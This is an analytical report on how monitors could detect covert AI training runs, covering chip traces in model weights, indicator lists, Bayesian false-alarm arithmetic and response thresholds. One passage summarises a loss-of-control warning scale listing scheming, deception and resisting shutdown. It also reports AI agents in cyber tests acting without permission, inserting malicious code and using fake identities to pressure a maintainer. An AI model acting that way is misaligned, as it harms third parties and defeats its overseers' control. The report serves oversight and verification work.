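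Better algorithms can produce the same gap. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. Suppose rivals needed 10^26 FLOP, and another developer matches them two years later with chips that could have performed only 10^25 FLOP. The requirement would by then have fallen to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so better algorithms would account for almost all of the gap. If the developer matched them after six months, it would still have needed about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times what its chips could have performed. That would be worth investigating, though the threefold figure is an average and a single advance might exceed it.

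A developer can also catch up through distillation, by training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* reports that all three American companies have complained of Chinese startups doing this with their models. Distillation may violate a company's terms of use, but it can improve a model without a training run large enough to exceed a compute threshold. Some apparent jumps in capability may come from preparing a model for the specific tests outsiders use.

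The absence of a jump is even weaker evidence, because a government that trained a model for codebreaking or weapons research might never let outsiders use it. The comparison works best for developers that publish their models, and those developers are also the least likely to be hiding one.

### Traces of chips in released weights

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published a method for identifying which kind of chip generated a model's initial weights. His group, Unemployment Labs, studied open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It reported traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. The United States requires a licence to export those chips to China.

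Before training starts, software fills a model with random-looking numbers calculated from a starting number, or seed. The chip divides this job among many parallel workers, and the number of workers depends on the chip's design. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, gives DePue's simplified example, in which one of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the same numbers go to positions 1, 41 and 81. Training overwrites most of these numbers, but a few can survive, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data.

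DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced the surviving numbers. A search that large will find some good matches by luck. He calculated that the best lucky match would be about 8 standard deviations above the level expected by chance, whereas the best matches for the six models were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it.

He also repeated the process on real chips. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and an older H100 reproduced none. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that for the earlier DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed.

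Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports that the method was also right about all 24 models whose developers had announced which hardware they used. This is good evidence, but with only 24 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 12% at the 95% confidence level. These results also provide little information about how often the method finds no pattern at all.

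An AMD MI300X chip with about half of its processing units switched off can produce the same layout. DePue ruled out this explanation for one of the six models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by checking values that Nvidia and AMD chips round differently. Of the 377 such values that survived, 363 matched Nvidia's rounding and none matched AMD's. The explanation remains possible for the other five models, but he considers it unlikely because someone would have had to configure a whole cluster in that unusual way.

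Independent confirmation was still limited in mid-November. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked the results. He did not name them, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers. A 14 November analysis cited by Soha found that the public files lacked data for two of the six models, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The method's results do at least differ between companies. It found traces of the older Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, in the newest models it examined from Alibaba, Tencent and three other Chinese developers.

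Even if every match is correct, the method identifies only the kind of chip that created the starting weights. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes Unemployment Labs as saying that this "supports, without proving," the inference that Blackwell chips were also used for the training. The six models may also have come from fewer than six large runs, because Moonshot developed Kimi K3.1-Pro from Kimi K3 and could have carried over the earlier model's traces.

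The pattern also does not show how large a run was. DePue estimated that DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell chips for six to eight weeks, based on the model's size and training data, but his full range is 250 to 4,500 chips. An inspector could hardly use an eighteenfold range to decide whether a run exceeded a compute threshold.

The weights also do not record where a model was trained. The Decoder cites an American official who believed DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were in Inner Mongolia, and Kasanmascheff mentions another official's allegation that Moonshot had used such chips in Thailand. Chips in the two places would leave the same traces, although one case might involve smuggling and the other a lawful rental. A developer that openly used restricted chips with permission would also leave the same traces, so they cannot show that anyone intended to hide a run.

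The method is most useful for checking a developer's account of a model it has released. If a company declared that it had only older chips and then published weights with Blackwell traces, a monitor would have good reason to ask where it got access to the newer ones. A covert operator would keep its weights private, so a monitor would need a leak or an informant to obtain them. Developers also know about the traces now. The official cited by The Decoder had already expected DeepSeek to remove signs of American chips before a release. DePue found no recognisable pattern in the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but a change of software could explain that just as well as an attempt to hide something.

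## How an indicator list is built

No sign described so far can establish a covert training run on its own, so a monitor has to combine several. An indicator list sets out which signs to collect, how much each one counts and how many justify a warning. Deciding this in advance makes it harder for analysts who already suspect a site to give extra weight to evidence that supports their suspicion.

### From a hypothesis to observable signs

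Building an indicator list starts with a precise hypothesis, such as "Country X will train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP at an undeclared site within the next year." This specifies who, how large, where and when, whereas "Country X is secretly developing dangerous AI" is too vague to test.

The analyst then lists the innocent explanations that could produce similar evidence. An undeclared building full of chips might be an ordinary data center whose owner neglected the paperwork, a cryptocurrency mine, a site where a company uses smuggled chips for commercial work, or a secret government computing facility that the agreement permits.

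The next task is to list the steps the run requires. The operator must obtain chips, a building, power, cooling, staff and data, keep the chips working for weeks, and store the finished weights. A run in a new building shares few visible steps with a run in an existing cloud data center, so each needs its own list. If the lists were combined, an operator using an existing data center would show no signs of construction, and its low score would be falsely reassuring.

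For each step, the analyst asks what somebody could observe. Each sign should be specific enough that two people looking at the same evidence would agree on whether it is present. "Unusual power use" is too vague, but "more than 10 MW for 30 days, varying by less than 10% between day and night, at a site with no declared data center" is specific enough.

### Testing each sign

Some signs are unusable as indicators because nobody can collect the data, which may be true of a rival state's electricity records. The list should also distinguish signs that analysts looked for and did not find from signs they had no means of seeing, because only a failed search is evidence that no covert training run is under way.

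A sign also has to appear early enough for someone to act on it. If arranging an inspection takes six weeks and the run takes 29 days, a sign that appears when training begins comes too late to stop the run, though it may still help investigators find the finished model.

Operators can suppress some signs much more easily than others. They can stop advertising jobs with little effort, but they cannot run 10,000 H100s without releasing about 10 MW of heat. A state that wanted to discredit the monitor could also plant false signs of a training run at an innocent site and invite journalists to the inspection, which would find nothing.

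Finally, the sign has to distinguish a covert run from innocent explanations. The analyst estimates how often the sign would appear if there were a covert run and how often it would appear if there weren't. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio, the natural measure of how strongly the sign supports the hypothesis.

This is why a necessary step can be a poor indicator. Suppose every covert run at a new site requires a large transformer, but so do 95% of ordinary data centers. A transformer is only 1.05 times as likely at a site with a covert run as at an ordinary data center, so finding one is almost worthless as evidence. Now suppose 30% of covert operators buy chips through a chain of shell companies, compared with 5% of ordinary ones. Looking for such purchases would miss most covert runs, but they would be six times as likely with a covert operator as with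 an ordinary one.

Necessary steps are most useful as indicators when they are missing, because their absence rules out a training run. For example, a building with a 1 MW supply and no generators cannot be running 10,000 H100s, even if an informant claims it is.

How strongly an indicator points to covert training depends on which innocent explanation the analyst considers. Shell companies may be six times as common among covert training projects as among commercial data centers, but a codebreaking agency might use them as often as a covert training project does. A monitor watching a state with many secret computing projects should therefore give shell companies much less weight.

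### An illustrative list

The table applies these tests to a run of about 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s. The strengths are guesses at how many times more likely each sign is to come from a covert run than from an ordinary AI or data center business. "Weak" means less than three times as likely, "moderate" three to ten times, and "strong" more than ten times. Nobody has measured these ratios, because no confirmed covert run is publicly known.

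| Indicator | Stage | Lead time before training | Commonest innocent explanation | Illustrative strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New substation at an undeclared site | Preparation | Months to a year | A factory or an ordinary data center | Weak |
| Large new cooling plant | Preparation | Months | An ordinary data center | Weak |
| High, steady power use | Preparation and execution | Weeks at most | A cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary data center | Weak |
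| Experienced AI engineers leaving for an employer they won't name | Preparation | Months to a year or more | A new company keeping its plans from competitors | Weak |
| 10,000 smuggled chips going to one address | Preparation | Weeks to months | Commercial work by a company evading export controls | Moderate |
| Camouflage, or false ownership papers for a data center | Preparation | Months | Permitted secret government computing | Moderate |
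| Insider report with details that others can check | Any | From months to none | An employee misunderstanding a permitted project | Strong |
| Weeks of training-like telemetry from thousands of chips declared as serving customers | Execution | None | Permitted training of many smaller models | Strong |
| Traces of undeclared chips in a model's weights | Finished model | None | Lawful rental abroad | Moderate |
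| A model much better than its developer's known chips should allow | Finished model | None | Better algorithms, or learning from another company's model | Weak |

Insider reports are the only strong sign available during preparation, and most of the others are weak. Telemetry, the other strong sign, appears only once training is under way, and a monitor cannot count on an insider coming forward in time. A monitor using the list would therefore get little warning by waiting for strong signs, but would flag a lot of ordinary construction by acting on weak ones.

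### One data center, counted three times

Multiplying the figures for several indicators overstates the evidence when the indicators tend to occur together. Suppose an analyst surveying industrial buildings finds one with a new substation, a large cooling plant and high, steady power use, and each sign is five times as common at covert training sites as at industrial buildings in general. Multiplying the three figures gives a ratio of 125 for the combination, which is too high because almost any large data center has all three signs. They are good evidence that the building is a data center but almost no evidence of what its chips are doing.

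To avoid this double counting, the analyst can assume the most likely innocent explanation is true and ask whether the next sign would still be surprising. At a building already known to be a data center, heavy power use is not surprising, but false ownership papers might be. A cautious analyst groups signs that share a likely cause and counts only the strongest in each group.

Indicators unrelated to construction can also share a single cause. Smuggled chips, a gap in customs statistics and traces of restricted chips in released weights might all result from one smuggling network that supplies commercial customers. Several reports may also trace back to one informant, as they did with Curveball.

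Grouping can also hide useful evidence when indicators that should match do not. If a site has enough cooling for 50 MW but the utility supplies only 5 MW, the owner may be waiting for more chips or generating power on site. The list should include this mismatch as a separate indicator.

### Warning levels and a format from another field

A list also needs rules for turning signs into warnings. A simple scheme might move a site from routine watching to closer study after one moderate sign, and raise an alarm only after a strong sign and a moderate one from different groups.

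*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, provides a more detailed format for a different hazard. It applies warning methods to loss of control, a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. The format is meant to detect dangerous behaviour by AI systems, not people hiding a project, so a high level on its scale would not be evidence of a covert run.

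A list for detecting covert training could use the existing distinction between an indicator, which is a behaviour to watch for, and an indication, which is a documented case of it. "Large chiller orders by an unknown company" would be an indicator, and an invoice for one such order would be an indication.

The seven indicators came from working-group discussions, interviews and crisis exercises. Three concern dishonesty: scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to comply), deception, and manipulation of vulnerable or poorly supervised people. The other four are resisting shutdown or correction, acquiring resources without permission, competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training, and gradually losing safe behaviour after release. Documented cases of these behaviours determine the warning level, on a scale with five levels above a baseline of zero.

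| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern across several real incidents, two or more indicators in the same system, or growing frequency or sophistication |
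| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control has failed, corrections do not work and harm is occurring on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no formal position on the current level in February 2026. By August, the Institute for Security and Technology was using the scale to rate real incidents. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) assigned Level 2 to a group of cases in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had acted against real systems without permission during cyber tests. In the case its analysts found most concerning, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

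The analysts identified three indicators in that case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. They chose Level 2 because the incidents had reached real systems and all pointed to unauthorised resource acquisition. The published scale includes three indicators in one case among its conditions for Level 4, and two in the same system among those for Level 3. The British testers reported no resulting harm, which would rule out Level 4 if that level requires all its conditions. But the scale joins the Level 3 conditions with "and/or", so the case seems to belong at Level 3 or higher.

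The analysts may have been rating the incidents as a group, and Level 2 may be sensible. But the example shows why a list should state whether one condition is enough or all must hold. Otherwise, a government could decide how alarmed to be and then choose the reading that fits.

The scale also counts indicators without weighting them. That would work badly for covert training, where a new substation and an engineer's detailed report differ greatly in their value as evidence.

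### The objection to lists centred on compute

The illustrative list depends heavily on chips, buildings and power. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold criticises this emphasis in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He is responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who expect states to threaten to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead, and so stop each other from dominating AI. This can work only if each state can see how far the others have got.

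Arnold argues that compute, chips and data centers may be poor measures of progress. New algorithms, new model architectures (how a model's calculations fit together) and more efficient learning from data could matter just as much. A monitor might count a rival's chips correctly and still miss the architecture that put the rival ahead. Arnold would keep tracking hardware but also track these other advances, along with talent and energy.

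His example is DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek designed to reason through math and coding problems. Its release in January 2025 surprised American officials and shook stock markets because the model had cost so little. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, training R1 cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, the base model it started from.

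DeepSeek's engineers write in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that they trained the base model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the base model's 2.79 million chip-hours with 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. The company reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train an experimental version of R1 and 80 hours to train the final one. The table converts these figures to FLOP at 40% utilisation.

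| Training | Chips | Chip-hours | Approximate FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100s | 30.8 million | 4.4 × 10^25 | 16 to 21 MW |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 2.8 million | 4 × 10^24 | 2 to 2.7 MW |
| R1 and its experimental version | 512 H800s | 0.14 million | 2 × 10^23 | 0.5 to 0.7 MW |

Arnold is right that a hardware-based list could miss this. A cluster of 512 chips running for less than 12 days would leave few outside signs, and even the base model's cluster was well below the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to be reliable.

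But R1 does not show that a developer can do without compute. DeepSeek could train it cheaply because it already had a base model, which had taken 2,048 chips eight weeks to train. That run used about four times the strictest proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP. The reinforcement learning for R1 might also have exceeded that proposal's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, though not if the chips ran at 10% utilisation. Under the other three proposals, neither run would have required even a licence.

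DeepSeek's figures are self-reported, and some people doubt them. If the company used more chips than it reported, the case would support tracking hardware more closely. Its chief executive has said the company's main problem is American bans on chip shipments, not money.

DeepSeek was also open about the work. It published a detailed account of the base model in December 2024, a month before R1 caused surprise, so part of the failure may have been that too few officials read it.

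### How much large runs still depend on compute

Broader evidence suggests that the most capable models still need very large training runs. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied how 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 scored on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They used regression to separate the effect of training compute from the effects of shared technical progress and differences between companies. For the highest-scoring models, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance.

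The finding relies partly on an estimate, because OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of GPT-4.5, the top model in the data. Mertens and colleagues also calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, which probably leaves out most reinforcement learning. The data end just as models like R1 were making reinforcement learning more important.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why better algorithms might not replace large clusters. Earlier researchers had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important improvements from small models, one at a time and in combination, and could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, even after adding estimates for untested improvements.

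Much of the rest seems to appear only in larger runs. The older LSTM design needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. An operator with a small cluster would therefore gain less from such an advance than a company with a large one. However, the largest model trained in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so applying the pattern to frontier runs requires a long extrapolation.

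*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises another possibility, that developers produced algorithms suited to large runs because their computing budgets were growing. Under a strict compute threshold, researchers would have good reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, so past trends might understate what a covert operator could achieve.

Arnold's objection is strongest for the research that comes before a large run. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) uses the original papers to estimate the hardware behind 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and finds that about half needed no more than eight H100s. The original transformer experiments ran on eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of one H100's speed.

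These figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work needed to show that an idea works at scale. Scher notes that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a team trying to push the frontier would eventually need a more visible cluster. The amount of hardware used for innovations has roughly doubled each year. Barnett calculates that if that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s. But a cluster of that size draws only about 1 MW.

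A compute-based list is therefore reasonable for finding large training runs but poor at finding the discoveries that make them more efficient. Satellites and customs officers cannot observe an algorithm, so adding "new algorithms" to the list would not fix this. The monitor needs signs that reveal one, such as a research paper, an insider's account or a model that performs unexpectedly well for its size, and a careful covert team would try to prevent all three.

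### Why lists need regular revision

An indicator list becomes less reliable as developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose a dangerous capability currently requires 10,000 H100s for a month. If the requirement falls threefold each year, a common estimate that Barnett also uses, about 1,100 chips would be enough after two years and 370 after three. Satellites can probably find the original cluster, but the smaller one would look like an ordinary commercial building.

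The change could be faster or slower. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the compute needed for a fairly low MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold in at most 26 months, or at least sixfold a year. At that rate, the 10,000-chip cluster would shrink to 1,000 chips in about 15 months. The 100-fold ceiling that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale over 11 years is only about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the same change would take five and a half years.

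The choice of indicators depends on what the monitor is trying to detect. If an agreement bans a fixed capability, the list has to cover smaller clusters every year. If a state mainly fears that a rival will overtake the best existing models, the runs it needs to detect may keep growing, and signs of large data centers will stay useful for longer.

Lists also become less useful as the watched party learns what is on them. An operator who knows that analysts look for cooling towers can spread its chips among buildings with ordinary air conditioning. In the telemetry tests by Rahman and Tajdari, the disguises that were hardest to detect came from a designer who had been able to study an earlier version of the classifier. A state using its own intelligence can keep its list secret, but the parties to an agreement may need to know what can trigger an inspection. They could publish the signs that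 are expensive to avoid, such as heat and chip purchases, and let analysts use unpublished ones as well.

An indicator can also become less useful because ordinary businesses change. Backup generators once helped analysts identify large data centers, but many new AI sites have few of them. If commercial developers start training across distant sites, heavy traffic between data centers will no longer be unusual, and analysts will have to give it less weight even if covert operators have changed nothing.

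Reviewing the list every six months would be reasonable while compute requirements are falling this quickly. Some events should prompt an earlier review, including a new generation of chips, a published method for training with less communication, a leak of the list, or a false alarm. At each review, analysts could apply the list to well-documented runs such as DeepSeek-V3 and to a sample of innocent sites. This would show which signs still appear at real training runs and which mostly flag ordinary businesses, though it will overstate how well the list detects covert runs because nobody tried to hide the documented ones. The monitor should also keep old versions of the list, because a sudden rise in alarms may come from a change to the list rather than a change in what operators are doing.

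## Base rates, thresholds and the number of false alarms

Suppose a monitor screens 1,000 large industrial sites, one of which is hosting a covert run, with a satellite image classifier that flags 95% of covert sites and wrongly flags 2% of the others. These numbers are invented, but most monitors would be glad to have a classifier this accurate. It will probably find the covert site, but it will also flag about 20 of the 999 other sites (999 × 0.02 = 19.98), so a flagged site has only about a 4.5% chance of hosting the covert run.

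### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the same answer and works for any base rate. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999.

Let C mean that a site hosts a covert run, and let E be the evidence. There are two ways to write the probability that both are true:

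P(E) × P(C given E) = P(C) × P(E given C)

The same equation holds for an innocent site, with "not C" in place of C. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E) and leaves:

P(C given E) / P(not C given E) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(E given C) / P(E given not C)]

The new odds are therefore the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In the example, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5, so an alarm raises the odds from 1/999 to 47.5/999, or 0.0476. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.0476 / 1.0476, or 4.5%. The alarm makes guilt about 45 times as probable, but the site is still very likely innocent because the probability of guilt was only 0.1% before the alarm.

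The classifier is much better at ruling sites out. The likelihood ratio for a site it does not flag is 0.05 / 0.98, which lowers the probability that the site is covert from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. This assumes that the classifier finds 95% of covert sites, including those whose operators have tried to disguise them.

An alarm from the same classifier would be much more likely to be correct if violations were common. If none of the 1,000 sites were covert, every alarm would be false. With 10 covert sites, a flagged site would have a 32% chance of being covert, and with 100 it would have an 84% chance.

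Published accuracy figures need careful interpretation because the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common training is. Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.39% of the alarms from their telemetry classifier were correct, but 62% of the runs they recorded were training. If only one chip in 1,000 were training at a site that had declared no training, about 3% of alarms would be correct at the same detection rate (98.9%) and false-positive rate (3.06%).

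A monitor would also have to correct the probability of training that their classifier gives for each stretch of readings. If the probabilities reflect a test set in which 62% of the readings come from training, an output of 90% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5.6. If only one chip in 1,000 were training, the correct probability would be about 0.6%.

Screening more sites also produces more false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts. Screening 30,000 of them for one covert run, at the same error rates, would produce about 600 false alarms, and a flagged site would have a 0.16% chance of hosting the run.

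A monitor can often improve those odds more easily by narrowing the search than by building a better classifier. Suppose investigators know that a missing shipment of 10,000 chips went to one of 20 sites and is now training a model. Each site's odds start at 1 to 19, and an alarm from the original classifier raises that site's odds to 47.5 to 19, a probability of 71%. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to "hoping to detect secret data centers", and the higher starting odds are a good reason for that preference.

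### What a second sign adds

Suppose the monitor then looks for armed guards and a double fence, which are present at 80% of covert sites and 5% of innocent ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. If guards and fences are independent of what the classifier measures, finding them at a flagged site raises the odds that it is covert from 0.0476 to 0.76, a probability of 43%. About one of the 20 innocent flagged sites would have guards and a fence, so the monitor would have to choose between roughly one innocent site and one covert one.

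But the innocent sites that the classifier flags are unlikely to be typical. Many will be ordinary data centers, which often have guards to protect customers' equipment. If 27% of the flagged innocent sites have guards and a double fence, the likelihood ratio falls from 16 to about 3 and the probability is only about 12.5%. Five innocent sites would then pass both tests.

The monitor can check for this overlap without knowing which site is guilty. Nearly all the flagged sites are innocent, so the share of flagged sites with guards and fences is close to the share among the innocent ones. If six of the 21 flagged sites have them, the assumed 5% is almost certainly too low.

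Koopmanschap and Barten point out that combining independent methods raises the chance of detection. This is true if the monitor investigates every site that fails either test, which in this example would find 99% of covert sites but produce 69 false alarms. Investigating only sites that fail both tests would cut the false alarms to one, if the tests are independent, but the monitor would miss 24% of covert runs instead of 5%.

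### Searching again every month

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when a monitor checks many sites repeatedly. Suppose each innocent site has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm in any month. A thousand such sites would produce an average of one false alarm a month, or 12 a year. If the alarms were independent, a company with ten innocent data centers would have about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm over ten years.

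A cryptocurrency mine that resembles a covert site in March will still resemble one in April, so 12 alarms might come from only a few places. Once investigators have explained an alarm, they can record the explanation and ignore similar alarms from that site. This saves a lot of work, but it also gives an operator a reason to get a real cryptocurrency mine cleared and then replace its machines with AI chips.

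The monitor could wait until a site triggers an alarm in two consecutive months. If each month's errors were independent, this would reduce false alarms from 12 a year to about one in 80 years. The real improvement would be much smaller because the causes of false alarms tend to persist. Waiting also delays the response, and 10,000 H100s could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in the month between the two alarms.

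Better control of chips could reduce the need for repeated searches. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip went into a monitored facility, the monitor would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. Such complete control seems unlikely because chips are currently being smuggled, so a cautious monitor would keep searching, though perhaps less often.

### Trading misses against false alarms

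Many detectors give each site a score, and the monitor decides how high a score must be to count as an alarm. The table shows five possible thresholds for the classifier in the example. Its figures are based on the assumption that the scores of innocent and covert sites form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres 3.7 standard deviations apart, which reproduces the original 95% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate.

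| Innocent sites flagged | Covert runs missed | False alarms among 1,000 sites | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 100 | 1% |
| 2% | 5% | 20 | 4.5% |
| 0.5% | 13% | 5 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 27% | 1 | 42% |
| 0.01% | 51% | 0.1 | 83% |

Reducing false alarms raises the miss rate only a little at first, but much more as the false-alarm rate nears zero. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% removes 80 false alarms and adds about four percentage points to the miss rate, while lowering it from 0.1% to 0.01% removes less than one false alarm and adds 24 points. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, shows the same pattern. Lowering both error rates together requires better evidence.

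The bottom rows are probably too optimistic. They depend on very few innocent sites having extreme scores, but cryptocurrency mines and secret government computing centers may look almost exactly like a covert run. A required score high enough to exclude these sites would also exclude real covert runs.

The best threshold also depends on who uses the detector. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for covert training would accept more false positives to catch every run, while a cloud company would set a higher threshold to avoid flagging legitimate customers. A government might therefore receive few warnings from cloud companies even if their detectors worked well.

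### When a probability justifies acting

Whether a 4.5% chance of guilt is high enough depends on what the monitor plans to do about it. Let p be the probability that a site is guilty, F the cost of acting against an innocent site, and M the cost of failing to act against a guilty one. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

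p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm and a missed covert run are equally harmful, the monitor should act when a covert run is more likely than not. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the monitor should act when the probability of a covert run exceeds 1%.

M should include only the loss that the action would prevent, minus any harm the action causes even when the site is guilty, so it differs between actions. The losses in the table are invented and in arbitrary units.

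| Response | F, cost if the site is innocent | M, net loss prevented if it is guilty | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Inspection | 100 | 500 | 17% |
| Military attack | 5,000 | 500 | 91% |

A request for information takes some staff time and causes little offence, so even one weak alarm can justify it. An inspection interrupts work, may expose trade secrets and uses up goodwill. An attack on an innocent site could kill people and start a war. Even if the site is guilty, an attack could provoke retaliation, which reduces the benefit of attacking. If the retaliation would do more harm than the run, no probability of guilt would justify an attack.

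With these costs, the classifier's alarm alone justifies a request but not an inspection. Guards and a double fence would justify an inspection if they are independent evidence, because the 43% probability is well above the 17% threshold, but not if the overlap reduces the probability to 12.5%. The monitor's decision may therefore depend more on how the signs overlap than on how accurate each one is.

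The formula gives strange results when someone assumes that a miss would do almost infinite harm. Suppose an analyst believes a covert run might lead to human extinction and multiplies every figure for M by a million. The threshold for an attack falls to 0.001%. A site that the classifier has cleared still has a 0.005% chance of hosting a covert run, so the formula would justify bombing all 1,000 sites to stop one run.

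The mistake is partly in leaving F unchanged. Attacking a nuclear-armed state might also cause a catastrophe, so a calculation that includes remote disasters from a covert run should include those from an attack. The formula also compares an attack only with doing nothing, when inspecting the 21 flagged sites might prevent most of the same loss while doing far less harm. Nobody knows the classifier's error rates well enough to tell a probability of 0.005% from one of 0.0005%. A monitor would be wise to set a high minimum probability for severe responses in advance, however bad it thinks a covert run would be.

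### Calibration without confirmed cases

All these calculations need error rates and probabilities that are roughly right. Analysts are well calibrated if about 10% of the sites they give a 10% chance of hosting a covert run turn out to have hosted one. Weather forecasters can check their calibration every day, but a monitor with no confirmed covert runs has to find another way to check its own.

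The simplest way to measure analysts' error rates is to test them on declared data centers without telling them which sites those are. The organizers mix images and records of the declared sites with those of other buildings, and count how many data centers the analysts find and how many other buildings they wrongly flag. The test needs many other buildings, because even if analysts flag none of 300, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level. To show that it is below 0.1%, they would have to examine about 3,000 without a mistake. The sample should also include many cryptocurrency mines and factories. Even a good test of this kind, like a review of documented training runs, gives little evidence of how many disguised sites the analysts would miss.

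Planted cases can test the whole warning process. With the consent of the government concerned, a small team might insert a false customs entry, a chip order from an invented company and a matching lease into analysts' everyday data. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Planted cases may also keep analysts alert, since people who never find what they search for tend to get worse at spotting it. But if the team plants them too often, analysts may come to expect more covert runs than there are. The team also needs a way to stop the exercise before a false warning reaches a minister.

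In an exercise with an active opponent, one team designs a covert project and another tries to find it. Rahman and Tajdari ran a small exercise of this kind, pitting disguises against classifiers. On unfamiliar disguises, their classifier caught an average of 92.2% of the training across all 20 families, but less than 90% in five of them.

A careful operator would choose the best disguise it could find, so the average is a poor guide to what it could achieve. The worst result was 43%. If the classifier in the example found only 43% of covert sites and still flagged 2% of the others, it would miss most covert runs, and just 2% of the sites it flagged would be covert.

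Real cases would be better than exercises, but the detected ones may also mislead. Epoch AI's central estimate is that public allegations cover less than half of the computing power smuggled into China. The undetected smugglers were presumably more careful on average, so indicators based on known cases would work best against careless smugglers. A monitor that learned what covert training runs look like from the first few it caught would have the same problem.

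Analysts can also record their probabilities and score them later, often with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. When events are rare, skill barely improves the score. Someone who gave all 1,000 sites a zero chance would score 0.001, while someone who used the classifier and Bayes' rule perfectly would score about 0.00096 on average. Analysts would learn more by forecasting related events that are common and easy to check, such as whether a building will have cooling equipment by June or whether a company will announce a new data center. Good scores on those questions would be some evidence of skill, though not of skill at spotting deliberate concealment.

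The remaining option is to ask experts, especially about the base rate, but their estimates can be very uncertain. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. Their central forecast was a 34% chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI system to speed up AI research tenfold. The 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%.

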